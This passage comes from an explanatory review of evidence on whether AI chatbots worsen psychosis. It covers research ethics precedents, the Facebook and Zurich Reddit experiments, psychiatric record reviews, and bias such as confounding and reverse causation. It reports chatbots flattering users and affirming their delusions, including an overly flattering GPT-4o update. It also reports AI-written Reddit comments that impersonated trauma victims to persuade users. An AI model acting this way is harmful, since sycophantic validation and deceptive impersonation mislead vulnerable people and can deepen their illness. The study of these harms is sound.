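Other studies take patients off their medication, either to observe them without it or to test a new drug. These "washout" studies caused much of the controversy of the 1990s. A former participant in one at the University of California, Los Angeles, died by suicide well after it ended, and a federal investigation followed. The timing leaves the cause uncertain. The Maryland follow-up can't show whether washouts are safe, because 22 of the 25 ketamine patients and all 25 in the comparison group had been through one, so any harm from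 the withdrawal would have appeared in both groups. Lahti and colleagues, however, cite other research in which short withdrawals had no effect on patients' long-term outcomes.

The National Bioethics Advisory Commission asked researchers for the protocols and consent forms from nearly 60 such studies. It received 13 sets, too few to generalize from. It found problems including recruitment that may have been coercive, incomplete disclosure of risks, and risks wrongly described as minimal.

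The National Bioethics Advisory Commission's *Executive Summary* recommends "heightened scrutiny" rather than a ban for studies that provoke symptoms or withdraw treatment rapidly. It also recommends that boards not approve studies of people with mental disorders if the research could be done with other participants. If a study carries more than minimal risk, an independent professional should normally assess each person's capacity to consent, and researchers should respect any objection, including one made partway through.

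Adults with capacity could still consent to a risky study that offered them no medical benefit. For people who lacked capacity, the commission wanted permission from a legal representative, plus either the person's own earlier authorization or approval through a new national panel. The panel could not approve a study that reasonable, competent people would decline to join.

### How a chatbot differs from a drug challenge

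In Maryland, the increase in symptoms passed within about 90 minutes, on a ward with staff present. The suspected harm from chatbots builds over days or weeks, mostly at home. If researchers shortened the exposure to an hour, it might be safe only because it was too short to produce the effect they want to study.

Researchers also have less control over the dose. They can measure ketamine in milligrams per kilogram of body weight, but the amount of validation a chatbot gives depends partly on what the participant types, so the most vulnerable participants would tend to receive the most validation.

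A chatbot is in some ways easier to control than a drug that has already been injected, because researchers can read every word and end the session immediately. But a participant can go home and continue the conversation with another chatbot, and no medication quickly removes a belief that someone finds convincing.

The content of the belief may be the most important difference. A volunteer who feels watched after an injection can attribute the feeling to the drug. If a chatbot persuades someone that their dead brother left messages, they have a transcript full of supporting reasons and may badly want the belief to be true. Explaining the experiment afterward might not undo the belief. It could also make matters worse, because a trial participant who came to believe that the chatbot was testing them, as Ms. A believed of ChatGPT, would be right.

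### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. It left out some posts containing positive words for one group, some containing negative words for another, and random posts for two comparison groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, found that people who saw fewer positive posts wrote slightly more negatively. The share of positive words in their posts fell by 0.1 percentage points. Seeing fewer negative posts had the opposite effect. The experiment measured only word counts, so it could not show whether anyone's depression worsened.

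Participants did not know about the experiment, but the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Kramer worked at Facebook and the other two were at Cornell University, whose board decided that the project did not fall under its program because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The academics were exempt from review because they received only anonymized data, according to Social Science Space's *On the Ethics of Facebook and Drawing the Right Conclusions* (2014). Susan Fiske, who edited the paper for the journal *PNAS*, told a journalist at The Atlantic that the researchers had reported Cornell approval for a "pre-existing dataset," in remarks quoted by Retraction Watch, a website that covers problems in published research. Yet the paper credits all three with designing the research, which is hard to reconcile with the academics having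 only analyzed existing data.

According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics of Facebook's study mainly complained that users had consented to nothing beyond the terms of service and that nobody outside the company had meaningfully reviewed the study. The journal's editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, responded with an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*. He accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the Common Rule, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Facebook later admitted that it had conducted the study the wrong way.

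### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They did not tell the users or the moderators. The AI was three to six times more successful than humans at changing people's minds, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025).

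Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes a post in which the moderators told users that the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers also had a separate AI guess users' age, race, gender, location and politics from their past posts. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers falsely told that AI the users had given informed consent.

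Unlike the Facebook study, this one went to a faculty ethics committee at the university beforehand. In April 2024 the committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding, and the researchers broke the forum's ban on AI comments. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators also say the team switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorized to arguments tailored to each user, without going back for review. In Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university says the lead researcher left in September and started the experiment only afterward.

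The researchers had checked each comment for harmful content and initially defended the study as too important not to run. After the moderators complained, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but called the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit banned the accounts and announced legal demands. The researchers then apologized and decided not to publish, and the committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities in advance.

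Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons that she would allow a study without consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth the risk. The researchers must also tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. She thought the Reddit study probably would not have qualified as low-risk because it included a fake trauma therapist. Secretly assigning people to a chatbot that affirms delusions would more clearly fail the low-risk requirement.

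### Why companies can run such tests without a board

According to the National Bioethics Advisory Commission, US federal rules on human research apply if a participating federal agency supports the research, the institution has formally agreed to follow the rules, or the study tests a drug, medical device or biological product under Food and Drug Administration rules. A company that pays for its own test of a general-purpose chatbot usually meets none of these conditions. It can then randomly give some users a more agreeable model without asking an ethics board, although privacy and consumer laws may still apply. Many universities have less freedom because they apply the rules to all their research on people.

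Defenders of company testing have a good argument when the company would otherwise release the change to everyone at once. A randomized comparison exposes fewer people and reveals more about the change's effects. This argument does not justify making a model more validating just to see whether users become ill.

Product tests may also measure the wrong outcome. Kramer and colleagues describe the Facebook experiment as a test of whether emotional posts are more engaging. A chatbot company with a similar aim could perfectly randomize how much its chatbot validates users and still learn nothing about relapse if it recorded only how often people returned. Outside researchers may not learn that the test took place.

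Yarkoni argues in *In defense of In Defense of Facebook* that many objections to the study are about how society regulates data use and consumer privacy rather than Facebook in particular. That may be fair to Facebook, but the gap in oversight remains. The risk to a user is the same whether a university or a company assigns the model. Strong criticism of published tests could also lead companies to keep running tests but stop publishing the results. A rule based on purpose, like the Swiss one, would cover a study designed to learn about delusions but might miss a test that made the same change to the model to increase engagement.

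### What the precedents leave open

None of these precedents supports giving people with a history of psychosis a delusion-affirming chatbot for weeks or months at home. The challenge studies relied on brief effects, close supervision and controlled doses, and the 180-day trial would have none of these. The precedents also weigh against secret assignment, and against enrolling people who cannot consent when others could take part. A company might be able to run any of these tests legally, but the same ethical objections would apply.

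A short, supervised session with healthy adults is easier to defend. Researchers could exclude anyone with a personal or family history of psychosis, use an invented claim instead of a belief about the participant's own life, and warn participants beforehand that the chatbot may mislead them. They could also set stopping rules, correct the claim at the end, and check on participants over the following weeks. The volunteer experiments that Østergaard called for through Aarhus University could fit within these limits. Similar sessions with stable patients would be harder to justify, and defensible only if studying healthy volunteers could not answer the question.

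Boards can more easily approve trials that make a chatbot less validating, and a later section describes chatbot trials they have approved. Even then, abruptly taking away a chatbot that someone relies on could carry risks, much like withdrawing a medication.

In a laboratory session, researchers can estimate how much more strongly healthy adults believe an invented claim after a chatbot agrees with it for an hour. To estimate how many people with a history of psychosis relapse within six months, they have to study people whose chatbot use they did not assign, starting with cases that doctors have already recorded.

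## Counting cases in medical records and public reports

Researchers can look for cases in psychiatric records without exposing anyone to a chatbot, and two teams have done so. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2025), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, used the records of the psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. Between September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release, and June 2025, the service saw 53,974 patients, and its staff wrote more than ten million notes about them. The researchers searched the notes for "chatbot," "ChatGPT" and ten variants of each, obtained by asking ChatGPT for likely misspellings. They found 181 notes on 126 patients.

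Two of the researchers independently read each note, judged whether chatbot use had potentially contributed to the patient's symptoms, and settled disagreements by discussion. They concluded that it may have contributed in 38 patients. The most common problem was worsened or consolidated delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidality or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Mania, depression, compulsions and the other categories each had fewer than five patients. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as for companionship or to understand their symptoms, and 20 had used them for practical tasks.

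The 11 cases may include people whose delusions the chatbot did not worsen, because the raters' instructions also covered delusions that were merely about a chatbot. The team could not describe individual cases for reasons of patient privacy, so readers cannot check how many were of this kind.

### The Vanderbilt records

Bergson and colleagues separated these two kinds of case. They started with 215,712 patients who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, searched their progress notes for AI-related keywords, and kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder. Two raters then discarded incidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups, with a third rater to break ties. Chatbot use had worsened the psychosis of 28 patients, which the team called "AI psychosis." Another 28 had delusions that merely featured AI,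 and 17 had used a chatbot neutrally, for example to look up recipes.

First-episode patients made up 61% of the AI psychosis group (17 of 28), compared with 29% of those who only had delusions about AI and 18% of the neutral users. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people in the early phase of psychosis may be particularly vulnerable. Julia Sheffield, who co-wrote the study, said in Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) that this is because such patients are trying to make sense of confusing new experiences and "are hungry for answers."

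Differences in how doctors take notes could produce the same pattern. A doctor meeting a psychotic patient for the first time has to reconstruct the past few weeks, and may well learn about nights spent on ChatGPT. One who has treated someone's schizophrenia for ten years may mention ChatGPT only because it came up in conversation. Nearly half of the neutral group had schizophrenia, compared with a quarter of the AI psychosis group. A first psychotic episode doesn't mean a patient was new to psychiatry. Sixteen of the 28 had previously been in a psychiatric hospital, so at least five of the 17 first-episode patients had been hospitalized for something other than psychosis.

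All 73 patients had a psychotic disorder, and the raters sorted them partly by whether the chatbot seemed to have made it worse, so the neutral users are not a control group in the usual sense. Comparing the groups can show how they differ, but not whether people who use chatbots become psychotic more often than people who don't.

Bergson and colleagues also found that 24 of the 28 cases were documented after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Far more people were using chatbots by 2026 than in early 2023, so more cases would be expected after that date than the 16 or so that an even spread over the study period would give. The notes identified the product as ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases, and the team says its design cannot establish causation.

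### Reports from users and families

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 185 accounts that a support group, the Human Line Project, collected through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-five came from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Clinicians working in pairs coded delusions as present in 102 accounts (55%). Fifty of those 102 also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The most common theme, found in 47 accounts, was that the AI was conscious. Thirty-nine of the 185 accounts mentioned a hospital admission, and four described a death by suicide.

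The validation rate of 49% could be too low or too high. It could be too low because relatives may never have seen the chats, and their form had no question about validation. It could be too high because people who report harm to a support group already suspect the chatbot, and may remember its agreement better than its objections. Only three accounts clearly mentioned a chatbot challenging someone's beliefs. The accounts were also difficult to code, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.52 for both delusions and validation, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

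Morrin and colleagues report a suspected first mental illness in 83 accounts, but many of these apparently healthy people may have had an earlier diagnosis, so the count may overstate how often chatbots make healthy people ill. Relatives and other observers submitted 53 of the accounts, and their form did not ask about previous diagnoses. Only eight of the 90 observers mentioned one, compared with 52 of the 95 users.

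Only 86 accounts gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI released the overly flattering update to GPT-4o and expanded ChatGPT's memory across chats, which could explain the cluster, but so could the timing of the survey. A person whose trouble began in May 2025 could find the form in August, while the episode was fresh. People who recovered in 2023 might never have heard of the group, and those whose episodes began in January 2026 might not have found it before February. The survey would probably have shown a peak in mid-2025 even if episodes had been equally common all along.

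Press reports are more often about deaths. Chung, Bernier and Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, found 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 reports with complete data on severity, 35 concerned a suicide, and only one cited police or medical documentation.

### What clinicians write down

The Danish staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, and only 0.2% of patients had a note that mentioned one. Far more people report using chatbots when researchers ask them directly. In a survey of 771 Dutch adults with a past or present mental health condition, cited in *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, 38% had discussed psychological complaints with generative AI. If even 10% of the Danish patients had used a chatbot for any purpose, that would be about 5,400 people, 43 times the number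 with such a note, and nobody knows how many of them came to no harm.

Patients often don't volunteer that they use chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 19.2% of young Americans surveyed had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. Of those, 63.3% had told nobody. Patients who do mention a chatbot may leave out what they discussed with it, as *The Parallel Consultation* notes of some reported cases.

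Uneven recording can lead to *detection bias*, a distortion that arises when researchers are more likely to find cases in some groups or periods than in others. Suppose chatbots worsen the delusions of 50 patients at a hospital every year, and staff ask 2% of patients about chatbots in 2023 and 20% in 2025. The records would show one case in 2023 and ten in 2025, even though chatbots harmed the same number of patients in both years.

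Chatbots appeared more often in the Danish notes over time, and Østergaard told Aarhus University that greater staff awareness probably explained part of the increase. The Vanderbilt study began after clinicians noticed more patients with AI-related delusions, according to Psychiatric News, so they were already alert to the problem. Press coverage continued while they wrote the notes. In January 2026, The New York Times published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization*.

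Awareness may also affect what clinicians believe about the cause. A psychiatrist who has read about AI psychosis might write that ChatGPT made a patient worse, whereas a colleague in 2023 would have written that the patient was spending his nights online. A rater who later uses the first note to classify the patient as a case of AI psychosis is largely repeating the psychiatrist's opinion.

Østergaard calls the Danish cases "the tip of the iceberg." The records almost certainly miss many patients who used chatbots, and probably some whom chatbots harmed. But some of the 38 patients might have deteriorated just as much without a chatbot, so 38 is not a minimum for the number harmed.

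### Vanderbilt's 0.013% and OpenAI's 0.07%

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) puts that at roughly 560,000 people, based on 800 million weekly users. Bergson and colleagues write that their figure of 0.013% "converges" with OpenAI's.

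| | Danish records | Vanderbilt records | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People counted | Patients with any psychiatric harm that a chatbot may have contributed to | Patients with diagnosed psychosis and notes of chatbot use that worsened it | Users whose messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania |
| Out of | 53,974 psychiatric patients | 215,712 mental health patients | All users active that week |
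| Period | 33 months | 40 months | One week |
| Share | 0.07% | 0.013% | 0.07% |

OpenAI's figure is more than five times the other, and even a match would mean little. The Danish share almost exactly matches OpenAI's, but the Danish share includes patients with eating disorders and compulsions.

The difference in time periods is enough to prevent a comparison between OpenAI's weekly figure and a yearly rate. If the same 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed signs of psychosis or mania every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%, but if they were different people each week, it would be 52 times as high, or 3.6%. OpenAI doesn't report which is closer to the truth.

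The figures also cover different people. OpenAI's figure includes users whom ChatGPT did not affect, such as a woman with long-standing schizophrenia who mentions her voices while asking for help with a letter. Vanderbilt's figure includes only patients whom the chatbot seemed to have made worse, as a share of everyone in mental health care, including people who never used a chatbot.

Many of the users OpenAI flags may not be ill. The company says it has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease. Suppose that 100 in every million users are psychotic or manic, and that a detector flags 90 of them, along with 6 in every 10,000 other users. It would flag about 690 people per million, or 0.07%, and 87% of them would be false alarms. These error rates are invented, but they show that even a low false-alarm rate could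 produce most of the flags. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods develop, so a lower figure next year would not by itself mean that fewer users were ill.

### How many cases coincidence would produce

Chance cases of psychosis among chatbot users are far more numerous now than in early 2023, when ChatGPT had about 100 million users. Chatbots now have about a billion, and Morrin and colleagues cite 900 million a week for ChatGPT alone. Jongsma, Turner and colleagues (2019), in *International incidence of psychotic disorders, 2002–17*, combined studies of adults aged 18 to 64 and estimated 26.6 new cases per 100,000 people a year. The expected number of new cases among a billion users is

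1,000,000,000 × 26.6 / 100,000 = 266,000 a year.

The 95% confidence interval around the incidence, 22.0 to 31.7, gives a range of 220,000 to 317,000. The real uncertainty is larger because most of the studies were European, their results varied widely, and some chatbot users are outside the age range. *External validation of a prognostic model to improve prediction of psychosis* found a rate of 36.0 among English primary care patients, which would bring the total to 360,000.

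About 5,100 of the 266,000 cases expected in a year would begin in any given week. Anyone who uses a chatbot every week will have used one in the week before becoming ill, so the timing is not evidence of a connection. The Human Line Project received 102 accounts of delusions, one for every 2,600 cases expected in a year.

Intensive use is rarer, so it is less likely to coincide by chance with a first episode in any one person. But if one user in 100 talks to a chatbot for hours a day, about 2,700 of these heavy users would still have a first episode each year by chance. That is far more than all the cases in the Danish records, the Vanderbilt records and the public reports combined.

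Chatbots could still be harmful. If they raised the incidence of psychosis among their users by 10%, they would cause about 27,000 extra cases a year, and a psychiatrist could not tell those patients from the other 266,000. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis*, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate the number of extra cases by asking readers about their friends and family. According to lennxa's summary, in a post of the same name, he used 4,156 responses to put the yearly incidence of AI psychosis between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, depending on how strictly one defines it. The stricter figure is about 4% of Jongsma and colleagues' incidence for all psychotic disorders. The survey at least has a known number of respondents, but they could not know whether their friends and family would have become ill anyway.

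### What a case-control study would add

The record reviews show that clinicians in two countries have treated patients whose delusions involved chatbots, so journalists did not invent the phenomenon. In some cases, the clinicians thought the chatbot had made matters worse. The Danish review gives researchers a reason to study suicidality and eating disorders as well as psychosis. But to find out whether chatbot use is more common among people who become ill, researchers need to know how common it is among similar people who stay well.

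A *case-control study* starts with people who have an illness and people who don't, then compares their earlier exposure. Researchers could enroll everyone in a region who has a first psychotic episode, whether or not the notes mention a chatbot. For each patient, they would choose two people of similar age from the same region who had not had an episode. They would ask everyone about chatbot use during the same calendar months, because it has grown quickly. At Jongsma and colleagues' rate, a region with 800,000 people aged 18 to 64 would have about 210 new cases a year.

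Suppose 40 of 200 patients and 40 of 400 controls had used a chatbot heavily. The odds of heavy use are 40 to 160 among patients and 40 to 360 among controls, which gives an odds ratio of 2.25. Because first episodes are rare, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the risks, so heavy users would have a little over twice the risk of other people.

The researchers have to question patients and controls in the same way. Suppose chatbots have no effect and 10% of each group uses them heavily, but the researchers rely on existing notes. If doctors discover 80% of the heavy users among 200 patients and only 20% of those among 400 controls, the notes will show 16 heavy users in the first group and 8 in the second. The odds ratio would be 4.3, entirely because of detection bias. Bergson and colleagues and Østergaard both recommend routinely questioning every patient. This would help researchers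 identify heavy users among the patients, but they would still need to put the same questions to people who are not psychiatric patients.

Patients with other psychiatric conditions would be easier to recruit as controls, but they may use chatbots unusually often, which could hide a real effect. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health* found that 27.7% of young people who had recently discussed their mental health with a physician had asked a chatbot for advice, compared with 19.2% overall.

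Several groups have proposed questions for clinicians to ask patients. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI* covers a patient's AI use, the reasons for it, attachment, reality and risk, and the effect on functioning. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends asking which models patients use, for what purpose, how often, and with what effect on their work and relationships. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?*, Sarma described a questionnaire on problematic use that his team is developing. It includes a question about whether the patient believes the chatbot has genuine feelings or its own consciousness.

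That question may help a doctor, but it would distort a case-control study. Psychosis itself makes people more likely to answer yes, so patients would score higher on "problematic use" even if chatbots had no effect. Questions about hours of use, models and topics before the first symptoms are safer, but they still depend on memory, and patients who have read about AI psychosis may search their past for chatbot use more thoroughly than healthy controls do. The researchers could check those memories against chat histories. Even if the histories confirmed that patients had used chatbots more heavily, the researchers would still need to find out whether that use started before the illness or because of it.

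## Confounding by indication and reverse causation

Drug researchers have long struggled to separate the effects of a treatment from those of the illness it treats. Doctors are more likely to prescribe SSRI antidepressants to people with severe depression, who are also more likely to be suicidal, so suicidal thoughts can look like a side effect of the drugs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* gives this as an example of *confounding by indication*, the bias that arises when the condition that leads people to an exposure also raises their risk of the outcome. An "indication" is a medical reason to prescribe something. Researchers faced the same problem with methylphenidate and psychosis, and a later section describes how they compared patients with themselves at other times.

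The pattern of doses can sometimes reveal the bias. *Pharmacoepidemiological Evaluation in Prostate Cancer* describes a Finnish study in which men who took diuretics died of prostate cancer at 2.6 times the rate of men who didn't. The ratio was highest, at 3.2, among men who had taken low doses for a year or less. If diuretics made the cancer deadlier, they would probably do more harm at high doses over many years, so it is more likely that doctors prescribed them to men who were already very ill. The amount of chatbot use is less informative, because a worsening illness can itself make the conversations longer.

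Confounding by indication is usually mild when the side effect has nothing to do with the illness. A severe infection, for instance, doesn't make people allergic to penicillin. Chatbots are closer to the SSRI example. Nobody prescribes them, but many of the reasons people talk to one for hours are also warning signs. Someone with insomnia is awake at 3 a.m. when their friends are asleep. Someone with racing thoughts wants a listener who can keep up, and someone with a grand new idea wants help developing it. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites research in which loneliness prompted Danish high school students to turn to chatbots for social support. *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions or "AI Psychosis"* lists sleep disruption and social isolation among the established risk factors for psychosis.

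*Reverse causation* occurs when an early stage of the outcome leads to the exposure. Øland, Ranch and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse causation bias*, studied this problem in research on the eczema ointment tacrolimus and a rare skin lymphoma. The lymphoma can look like eczema, and patients with its most common type typically wait three to four years for the correct diagnosis. Meanwhile, doctors may prescribe corticosteroid creams and switch patients to tacrolimus if the creams fail, which is more likely if the patient has cancer. Øland and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of patients in whom the ointment had no effect on cancer. Tacrolimus users still had a median of 3.1 times the lymphoma rate of corticosteroid users, and the difference was statistically significant in 99.7% of the simulations.

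In psychosis, the equivalent of the undiagnosed lymphoma is the *prodrome*, the weeks or months of early, often unrecognized symptoms before an episode. Whether it causes confounding or reverse causation depends on the outcome being studied. Suppose a man grows suspicious of his neighbors in June, starts discussing them with a chatbot in July and enters a hospital in September. If the outcome is hospital admission, his suspicion is a confounder because it led to both the chats and the admission. But if a study measures the start of the illness, and the illness started in June, this is reverse causation because the illness led to the chats.

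A confounder doesn't have to be the reason for the exposure, as it is in confounding by indication. Age, for example, is a confounder even though it isn't why people use ChatGPT. Researchers can easily adjust for age because every medical record includes it, but few records include why someone started talking to a chatbot. Selection bias, by contrast, comes from how people enter the study. The Human Line Project, for example, collected accounts from people who already suspected a chatbot of causing harm.

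Even if the illness came first, chatbot use may have made it worse. Olisaeloka and colleagues consider it equally plausible that a psychiatric vulnerability leads people to use chatbots intensively and that this use then worsens their condition. An association between chatbot use and illness could therefore be partly reverse causation and partly a real effect of the chatbot.

### A false risk ratio of 2.8

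To see how large the bias could be, suppose that 2% of a population of 1,000,000 people are in a prodrome. Forty percent of them use chatbots heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else. The risk of a crisis over the following months is 5% for people in a prodrome and 0.1% for the others, whether or not they use a chatbot.

| | Heavy users | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| In a prodrome | 8,000 | 12,000 |
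| Crises among them (5%) | 400 | 600 |
| Not in a prodrome | 98,000 | 882,000 |
| Crises among them (0.1%) | 98 | 882 |
| All crises | 498 among 106,000 | 1,482 among 894,000 |
| Crises per 1,000 people | 4.7 | 1.7 |

In this example, heavy users have about 2.8 times other people's risk of a crisis, even though the chatbot has no effect on that risk. Fewer than 8% of heavy users are in a prodrome, but they have 80% of the crises among heavy users. A larger study would make the estimate more precise without removing this bias.

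### Two surveys that cannot show which came first

Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in April and May 2025, about 10% of whom used AI at least daily. They measured depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and adjusted for age, income, education and other demographic factors. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it every day scored 1.08 points higher, about a sixth of a standard deviation. Those who used it several times a day scored only 0.86 points higher than never-users, so the most frequent users did not have the highest scores. Daily users had 1.29 times the odds of at least moderate depression (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.46), and the odds ratio was highest, at 1.54, among people aged 45 to 64.

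The team also found that personal use was associated with depression, but use for work or school was not. This would be expected if personal conversations were harmful, but also if depressed people sought comfort from chatbots. Perlis and colleagues write that their results are equally consistent with causation in either direction, or in neither. They didn't ask about earlier psychiatric diagnoses. Adjusting for social media use barely changed the results, which they take as a sign that the association does not simply reflect time online. But the correlation between AI use and social media use in this survey was 0.00, so the adjustment could not have changed much.

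In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on the association between Generative AI use*, Chris Ferguson, a psychologist at Stetson University, overstated his case when he called the correlations too small to worry about. About 26% of people who used AI less than daily had at least moderate depression, and odds 1.29 times as high would correspond to about 31%. If AI caused the whole difference, about five in every 100 daily users would be depressed because of it. His stronger objection is that depressed people tend to overestimate how much they use technology, which could produce an association even if they used AI no more than anyone else.

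*New Horizons in Higher Education*, a survey of 298 health sciences students in the United Arab Emirates, also found more depression and anxiety among chatbot users. Its statistical model treated depression as the predictor and chatbot use as the outcome, the reverse of the American survey's model. The researchers concluded that the association probably reflects help-seeking, but their data can't show that either. Researchers choose which variable a regression treats as the outcome, and that choice is not evidence of which came first.

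Buck and Maheux studied something closer to psychosis. In July 2025 they gave Americans aged 18 to 25 the Prodromal Questionnaire, which asks about unusual experiences and how distressing they are. Of the 846 who had used generative AI, 241 scored above the cutoff for elevated risk. Twenty-two percent of this group used chatbots several times a day, compared with 9.9% of the low-risk group (odds ratio 2.56, 95% confidence interval 1.71 to 3.83). The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard a chatbot as a therapist (46.5% versus 22.0%). The groups did not differ clearly in how often their sessions lasted more than half an hour, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a twofold difference in the odds.

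The survey also listed 16 delusion-like statements about AI. Each was endorsed by 13.3% to 30.7% of the elevated-risk group and 2.8% to 14.7% of the low-risk group. For example, 17.0% of the elevated-risk group and 3.1% of the low-risk group agreed that AI gives them facts about how others are working to harm them. The most popular statement, which describes AI as a scheme by the powerful to control the world, could be a political opinion.

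Some of this association probably comes from measuring the same thing twice. A person who feels watched may report it on the Prodromal Questionnaire and again when asked whether AI is monitoring them. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that their measures may overlap. As in the depression survey, they questioned people only once. Scoring above the questionnaire's cutoff also does not establish that someone is in a prodrome. Identifying one requires a clinician's assessment, and far more young people exceed the cutoff than will ever develop a psychotic disorder.

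Even so, the survey gives a rough idea of how strongly early symptoms are associated with frequent use. Replacing the hypothetical population's 40% and 10% with the survey's 22% and 9.9% lowers the false risk ratio from 2.8 to 1.7. The real bias could be larger, because people in a true prodrome might differ more from their peers than people who score highly on a questionnaire do.

Surveying people more than once can help establish the order of events. The scoping review cites a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but not the reverse. This supports the view that distressed teenagers turn to chatbots to escape. Repeated surveys are less informative about psychosis, because a short episode can begin and end between them. The next section describes an attempt by Perlis's team to imitate a randomized trial.

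### Adjusting for too little or too much

Comparing heavy users with other people who have the same psychiatric diagnosis does not fully remove the confounding, because a prodrome is usually absent from the records until the episode that reveals it. Suppose that doctors have recorded a psychiatric diagnosis for a quarter of the 20,000 people in a prodrome, and for nobody else. In the diagnosed group, heavy users and other people have the same 5% risk, as they should. Among the 995,000 people without a diagnosis, however, heavy users still have about 2.6 times the risk of other people, because 15,000 of the 995,000 are in a prodrome that no doctor has recorded.

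Researchers could instead measure symptoms directly, for example by giving everyone the Prodromal Questionnaire. But if the chatbot has already affected the answers, adjusting for them can hide harm it caused. In a hypothetical study, 10,000 heavy users and 10,000 light users start out equally healthy, and heavy use raises the share with severe suspiciousness from 10% to 30%. The risk of a crisis is 5% for people with severe suspiciousness and 0.5% for the rest. The heavy users then have 185 crises and the light users have 95, so heavy use almost doubles the risk. But if the researchers compare only heavy and light users with the same level of suspiciousness, they will find the same risk in both groups and miss the harm.

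This is *overadjustment*, in which adjusting for a variable increases bias. The suspiciousness in the example is a *mediator*, a step by which the exposure causes the outcome. As the title of *Not always towards the null* indicates, overadjustment doesn't always shrink the estimated effect towards zero. Suppose many of the heavy users became suspicious because of the chatbot, while most of the suspicious light users have a serious inherited illness. If the illness is more dangerous, the suspicious heavy users will have fewer crises than the suspicious light users, and heavy use will appear protective. The same paper cites a review in which about seven in ten studies of multiple risk factors adjusted each factor for all the others, a practice that makes such errors likely.

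Researchers need to measure symptoms before heavy use begins so that they don't adjust for the chatbot's effects, but they can also measure too early. If a prodrome starts in March and leads to heavy use in April, a January questionnaire will miss it, and a May questionnaire will capture it along with anything the chatbot has added. Short, frequent questionnaires could reduce both problems, but wouldn't solve them for someone whose symptoms and chatbot use increased in the same week.

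Drug researchers sometimes reduce reverse causation by ignoring outcomes that occur soon after the exposure starts. Cancer studies usually ignore the first year or two. Øland and colleagues point out that this fails if diagnosis takes longer than the chosen period, while a very long period risks discarding real effects. This trade-off is worse for chatbots. Many people have psychotic symptoms for more than a year before treatment, so ignoring the first few months would leave much of the bias in place. But Ms. A entered the hospital soon after she began using ChatGPT, so even a short period would exclude her.

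### Checking the bias with negative controls

Researchers who cannot measure a prodrome can still look for signs of it by repeating the analysis with a *negative control*, a substitute exposure or outcome for which any association cannot be causal. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for detecting bias this way. The control must have no causal link to the the variable that was not replaced, and it must be subject to the same biases as the one it replaces.

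Heavy video game use is a possible negative control exposure. If games are harmless and 40% of people in a prodrome play them heavily, compared with 10% of everyone else, heavy players will have 2.8 times the risk of a crisis, the same ratio as for heavy chatbot users. The researchers would then know that a ratio this large can arise even when the exposure has no effect.

A weaker result would be harder to interpret. If only 15% of people in a prodrome played heavily, heavy players would have 1.3 times the risk. A researcher might conclude that bias explains a small part of the 2.8 ratio for chatbots and that chatbots cause the rest, although in this example chatbots have no effect. The comparison with games understates the bias because games attract people for different reasons. A man who thinks he has overturned modern mathematics has an obvious reason to open ChatGPT and much less reason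 to play a racing game.

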